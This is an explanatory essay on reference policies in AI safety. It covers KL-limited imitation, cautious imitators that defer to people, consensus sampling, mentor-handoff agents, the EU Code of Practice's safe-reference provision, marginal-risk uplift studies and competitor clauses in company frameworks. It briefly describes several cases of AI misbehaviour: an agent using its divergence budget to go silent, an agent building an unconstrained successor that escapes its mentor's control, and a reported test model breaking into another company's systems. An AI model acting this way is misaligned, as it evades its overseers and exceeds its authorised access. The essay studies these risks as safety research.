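Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total budget halves the average divergence per token. This did not make the agent more like Mixtral in how often it gave empty replies, as their share stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

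The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small KL budget to steer an imitator into simple behaviour. It does not confirm that a short description makes reward-maximising behaviour likely, since silence is simple whatever the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that both Mixtral and their training method are too weak to show the failure the theorem describes directly.

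The results are less clear about the gap between the model and real people. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. That is plausible but unmeasured, and Mixtral's training text may include worksheets or templates with blanks after the speakers' names. Twenty nats allow a factor of 485 million, so an agent held close to a perfect model of real teachers might sometimes have stayed silent too. Telling the two explanations apart would require an agent held close to real teachers rather than to a model of them, which nobody can build.

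### Taking the lowest plausible probability

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using a different kind of imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many models, while this one gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person what to do.

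Suppose three models of the administrators are equally plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress logs | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Remove old installers | 30% | 39% | 25% | 31.3% | 25% |
| Delete backups | 0% | 1% | 10% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 15% |

An agent that is certain to delete the backups incurs a penalty of 3.3 nats relative to the average. Relative to the lowest probabilities, any chance of deleting them makes the penalty infinite, because model A assigns deletion zero probability.

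To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models. If the true model of the people starts with weight w and α is less than δ · w, the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

The safety proof is short. Let μ(x) be the people's true probability of an action x, let ν(x) be the lowest probability among the plausible models, and let π(x) be the agent's. As long as the true model is in the set, ν(x) cannot be higher than μ(x). Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so

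Σ π(x) · ln( π(x)/ν(x) ) ≥ Σ π(x) · ln( π(x)/μ(x) )

The left side is KL(π‖ν) and the right side is KL(π‖μ). Any agent within 10 nats of this cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the people, so it cannot do anything the people never do.

This restores the guarantee designers would have had if the people themselves were the reference, including the weak protection a KL limit gives against rare disasters. The inequality between ν and μ works equally well with max-divergence, so a designer could combine this imitator with that stricter limit.

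### The cost of asking for help

An agent that always chooses its own actions uses up some of its KL budget whenever the plausible models disagree. In the example, the lowest probabilities add up to 85%, so any policy that never asks for help has a KL divergence of at least −ln 0.85, or 0.16 nats, per action. If every decision were like this one, a budget of 10 nats would run out after 61 actions. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to choose an action, ideally handing the decision to a person.

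How often the imitator asks for help depends on how quickly its models come to agree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator without a reward-seeking agent in a simulated travel agency. It had to learn how an employee picks restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. There were about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

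They also prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all steps, is finite, so the probability of asking fades over time. The upper limit on that sum is extremely loose. If all the models start with equal weight, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the travel agency, so it does not explain why so few questions were enough. The limit grows with the cube of 1/α, so a designer who wants more certainty about keeping the true model has to accept a much weaker limit on questions.

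Both guarantees also assume that one of the models describes the people exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic. They also concede that they have no general advice for setting α, because the right value depends on the true model's starting weight, which is unknown.

The full method needs far too much computation for a system the size of a language model. A developer could instead train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Several networks trained on the same data might all make the same mistake in a new situation.

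Staying close to human behaviour also limits superhuman performance. In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replied that if designers can extend a reward to new situations, they can probably extend a notion of normal behaviour too. The first commenter thought rewards extend further, because people can recognise a cure for malaria even if finding it took steps that no person would have thought of. That seems right about recognising success, but the reward would also have to account for harm done along the way, which is the problem designers wanted a reference policy to address.

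### Agreement among several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a more practical method that also relies on low probabilities but does not require a true model of anyone. It assumes that at least s of k models are safe but does not require knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that answer, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it returns no answer.

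In each round, the probability of producing a particular answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. This cannot exceed the average among the safe models, so over R rounds the risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the safe models' average risk. If three of five models are safe, each gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and R is 10, the overall risk is at most one in 100,000, however the other two models behave.

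Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless models may overlap so little that the algorithm rarely answers. Long answers are especially hard for methods that need agreement at every step. If the plausible models in the cautious imitator overlap by 95% at each token, it will write 200 tokens without asking for help only about once in 28,500 attempts. Kalai and colleagues' method compares whole answers, which can help, but its guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so information leaks can still add up over many prompts.

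### New events as a reason to stop

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) bases a safety mechanism on the argument about unprecedented events. The agent chooses actions freely most of the time and has no KL penalty. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it consider rewards as low as −L possible, where L is a large number. If the total reward it expects, scaled to the same range, falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

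An open-minded predictor cannot rule out that a new event E will bring a reward of −L forever. As in the earlier proof, programs that predict this have made the same predictions as their originals until now, so they keep a share of the weight of roughly 2^(−K(E)). If L is large enough, even this small share pulls the expected reward below −1. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to cause E, as long as

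L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant. Either a mentor causes the event first or nobody does. If the mentors are themselves short programs, the agent never takes an action that all of them would avoid, which mirrors the result for the cautious imitator. Human mentors are not short programs, so for them this version would require an enormous L.

Guarding against even a moderately complicated event, one that takes 100 bits to describe, requires an L of at least 10³⁰ × 2^C. The proven limit on how often the agent hands control to a mentor for safety is proportional to L, so here it allows an impractical number of interruptions. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, which rules out some achievements that its mentors could not manage. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop.

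This agent is not computable either, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what can go wrong when a learned model of the world replaces the ideal predictor. Suppose an agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices, and every sequence of choices succeeds half the time except "no" 20 times in a row, which succeeds 25% of the time. The learned model wrongly predicts 75% for that sequence and is right about all the others. If the training data come from random choices, the sequence appears about once in a million attempts, so the model's KL error is less than a millionth of a bit. But an agent that plans with this model will choose that sequence.

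A learned model that hands over control at the right moments can still be unsafe the rest of the time. In another of Suwandi's examples, there are two equally likely worlds and two actions, each of which succeeds in only one world. The ideal agent rates the actions equally and takes the first, while the learned model slightly overrates the second and takes that. Both expect to succeed about half the time, so neither hands over to the mentor. In the world where only the first action works, the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned model always fails, however small its error is.

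## Regulation, company policy and the models already available

Regulators and AI companies often judge a new model against models that people can already use. These reference systems exist and their developers can test them, which is an advantage over an idealised imitator or a world without the agent. But they may not have been shown to be safe, and each new release changes which models are available.

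### Safe reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to the public. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every participating company must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

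The chapter lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Like safe policy improvement, this requires only that the new system be no worse than an existing one. Companies make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

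1. It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. Otherwise, it must have completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, must have received the report.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. It also assumes it for other models if the company has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the parameters.
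3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. These benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
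3. The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

A company whose model qualifies must explain in its report to the AI Office how it meets all these conditions. In return, it gets the following relief:

| Usual duty | Relief for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | No duty for that risk |
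| Give outside evaluators free access after release | No duty for that risk |
| Update the report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | No duty if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report where this helps to assess or reduce risk | No duty |

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that shows that its large Claude Opus model is safe and then applies similar safeguards to the smaller Claude Sonnet. The provision works well here because a smaller model from the same family is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that the larger one lacks. A clearly more capable model would fail the benchmark condition and need the full assessment.

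### How strong the comparison is

The benchmark condition depends on the quality of the benchmarks. The Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks as still in development and recommends using them alongside tests of capability. Small tests also produce noisy comparisons. If two models each answer about half of 200 questions correctly, and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing this to one point would take about 19,000 questions. Companies following the Code must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such errors, but the Code does not specify its size.

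The condition about known differences depends on how well a company understands its models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

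Models released before July 2025 can become references without going through the Code's assessment. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released before the chapter, as models covered by these rules. The only evidence that such a reference is safe may therefore be that there is no known reason for concern. The fixed date at least prevents companies from using newer models as references without assessment.

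The Code allows minor gains to be disregarded, so small increases might accumulate from one model to the next if a similarly safe model could itself become the next reference. The text seems to prevent this for models that used the exemptions, because a newer reference must have completed the full assessment, and the Code elsewhere treats the exempted parts as unfinished. A looser interpretation would let each such model serve as the reference for the next.

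If a reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the work it skipped. This rule does not require the company to withdraw the new model in the meantime. The company may have to act sooner under another provision, which can require it to update its report after a serious incident involving a similar model.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrections. Its first known steps concern incidents at the companies, which Euronews called the rules' first enforcement test in October 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU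 GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) interprets a different part of the Code, which covers who in a company is responsible for risk. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often companies use the "similarly safe" provision, because companies do not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. The drafters recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

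### Marginal risk

The Code also exempts a model from its cybersecurity requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Someone who stole the weaker model would gain little, since a better one is already available. This argument is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to that already posed by existing tools.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models with downloadable parameters. They compare these models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. An assessment has six steps:

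1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found little marginal risk from using the open models of the time to search for software flaws, partly because defenders could use them too. They found more cause for concern about fake sexual images of real people. Such findings can quickly become outdated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a closed model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

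The case for assessing marginal risk is strong when the information or ability is freely available, because comparison with existing tools focuses attention on what a restriction would achieve. If a model refuses to explain something that is in every chemistry textbook, the refusal protects nobody and makes studying harder. An absolute test, based only on whether a tool could contribute to an attack, would also rule out libraries and search engines.

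The comparison with models already available is harder to apply when several companies can each point to the others. Suppose two companies release models with the same dangerous ability. If the comparison takes the other company's release as given, neither release counts as adding risk, yet the world would be safer if neither model existed. Likewise, Alice's theft of Bob's golf clubs counts as harmless if Eve would have stolen them a moment later.

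### Measuring uplift with a control group

An uplift study measures marginal risk by experiment. Researchers give people the same task, assign them at random to groups with different tools, and compare the results. The control group's tools are the reference system. When the real task would be dangerous, researchers use a safer one that needs similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble parts of a virologist's work. One group could use language models, and the control group had the internet without them. The main results were:

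| Result | Control group | Group with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main series of tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with language models did better in four of the five tasks, and a later pooled analysis estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

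The first row comes from only nine successes, five in the control group and four in the other. By a rough calculation, the trial could not exclude an increase of six percentage points, which would nearly double the control group's success rate. The results are good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. They also do not establish what later models can do.

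The choice of control group can change the conclusion. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported a smaller trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The Opus 4 score was 2.5 times the internet-only score but only 1.5 times the Sonnet 4 score.

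Both ratios are correct. The first measures what Opus 4 adds when people already have search engines, and the second measures what it adds when they already have Sonnet 4. A developer that set its limit at a doubling would reject the model on the first comparison and accept it on the second. If the control group uses an earlier model, the ratio leaves out any danger that model introduced, even if the same company released both models.

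### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some companies apply similar reasoning to their safeguards. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions. OpenAI would have to:

- confirm that the risks have really changed;
- announce publicly that it is making an adjustment;
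- judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

The last condition limits a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases a similar model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could then lower its own figure to just above 50%. A competitor with the same clause could not respond by going lower, because the clause would require it to be more protective than OpenAI. But the least careful developer still determines how low the others can go. If a third company released a model that blocked 10%, the limit would fall to just above 10%.

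Whether the condition about severe harm prevents this depends on the reference. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm in absolute terms, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But the condition concerns the increase in risk from the adjustment, which may look small once the competitor's model is available.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework objected to this clause. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the framework does not commit the company to any particular protection.

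OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, as Constantin notes. Two weeks later it still applied the existing framework to Astra, and its announcement linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act. If OpenAI weakened a safeguard under the competitor clause, it would still have to meet its duties under that law.

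Other companies have also linked their policies to what the rest of the industry does. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, its adoption of the safety measures depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, reserved its highest risk category for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so an ability already available elsewhere might not count. In February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe.

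### Small steps from a moving reference

A series of releases can greatly increase the danger even if each adds little to the one before. Suppose the models now available create a 0.1% chance per year of a catastrophic attack. A regulator accepts any release that raises this risk by at most a tenth, relative to the models available at the time. If every release uses the full allowance and nothing else changes, the risk grows as follows:

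| Releases | Risk per year | Increase over the previous release | Multiple of the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 12 | 0.31% | 10% | 3.1 |
| 24 | 0.98% | 10% | 9.8 |
| 36 | 3.1% | 10% | 31 |
| 48 | 9.7% | 10% | 97 |

With one such release a month across the industry, the risk becomes almost 100 times larger in four years, even if every developer follows the rule. Each release adds about 0.095 nats to the log ratio, so 48 releases add about 4.6. The risk compounds in the same way when developers repeatedly reset the reference policy during training.

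An uplift study would probably miss the individual steps. Researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, roughly 20 times as many as in the biology trial, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in participants' success rate from 50% to 55%. A smaller study would usually find no significant difference between one model and the next, so a regulator who treated that result as proof of safety could approve the whole series.

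Defenders of marginal risk can reply that better vaccines, software repairs or screening of orders for genetic material would cancel the increase if they cut the risk by about 9% between releases. Small steps also give people time to find such defences. But comparing only successive models does not show whether the defences are keeping up, so someone also has to estimate the total risk.

### Fixed dates and absolute ceilings

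One remedy is to fix the reference at a particular date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does this in its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks, which compares the help a model gives to novices with the tools available in 2021. A later model therefore cannot appear harmless just because it is only slightly better than last year's. The framework's competitor clause, however, lets the required safeguards change in response to new releases.

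A comparison with a fixed date becomes harder to make as time passes. Researchers can take AI models away from a control group, but they cannot remove what its members have already learned from them, and ordinary search engines now include AI answers. The comparison also becomes somewhat less useful in practice. If models with a dangerous ability have been free to download for years, a new model with the same ability still looks dangerous relative to 2021, even though withholding it would achieve little. A regulator could use the fixed date to measure how far the risk has risen, and a comparison with what is already available to judge what another restriction would achieve.

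The alternative is an absolute ceiling. In the example, a ceiling of 1% per year would stop the 25th release. A rule that allowed at most ten times the original risk of 0.1% would stop the same release, but it requires only an estimate of the ratio. The ceiling requires an estimate of the risk itself, which is much harder to make for an attack that has never happened.

A ceiling could also be unfair to the 25th developer, whose release would be blocked even though it raised the risk by no greater a proportion than each of the previous 24. Blocking that release would not reduce the risk from the earlier models. To reduce that risk, a regulator would have to require stronger safeguards for models already in use, which is possible for models that run on a company's servers but not for copies people have downloaded.

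The EU Code already contains a form of ceiling. Companies must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may release the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But they choose the levels and the criteria themselves. Martino Lena objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, and proposes a public classification of the choices behind safety claims, such as what counts as safe and when a company stops testing. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in regulation.
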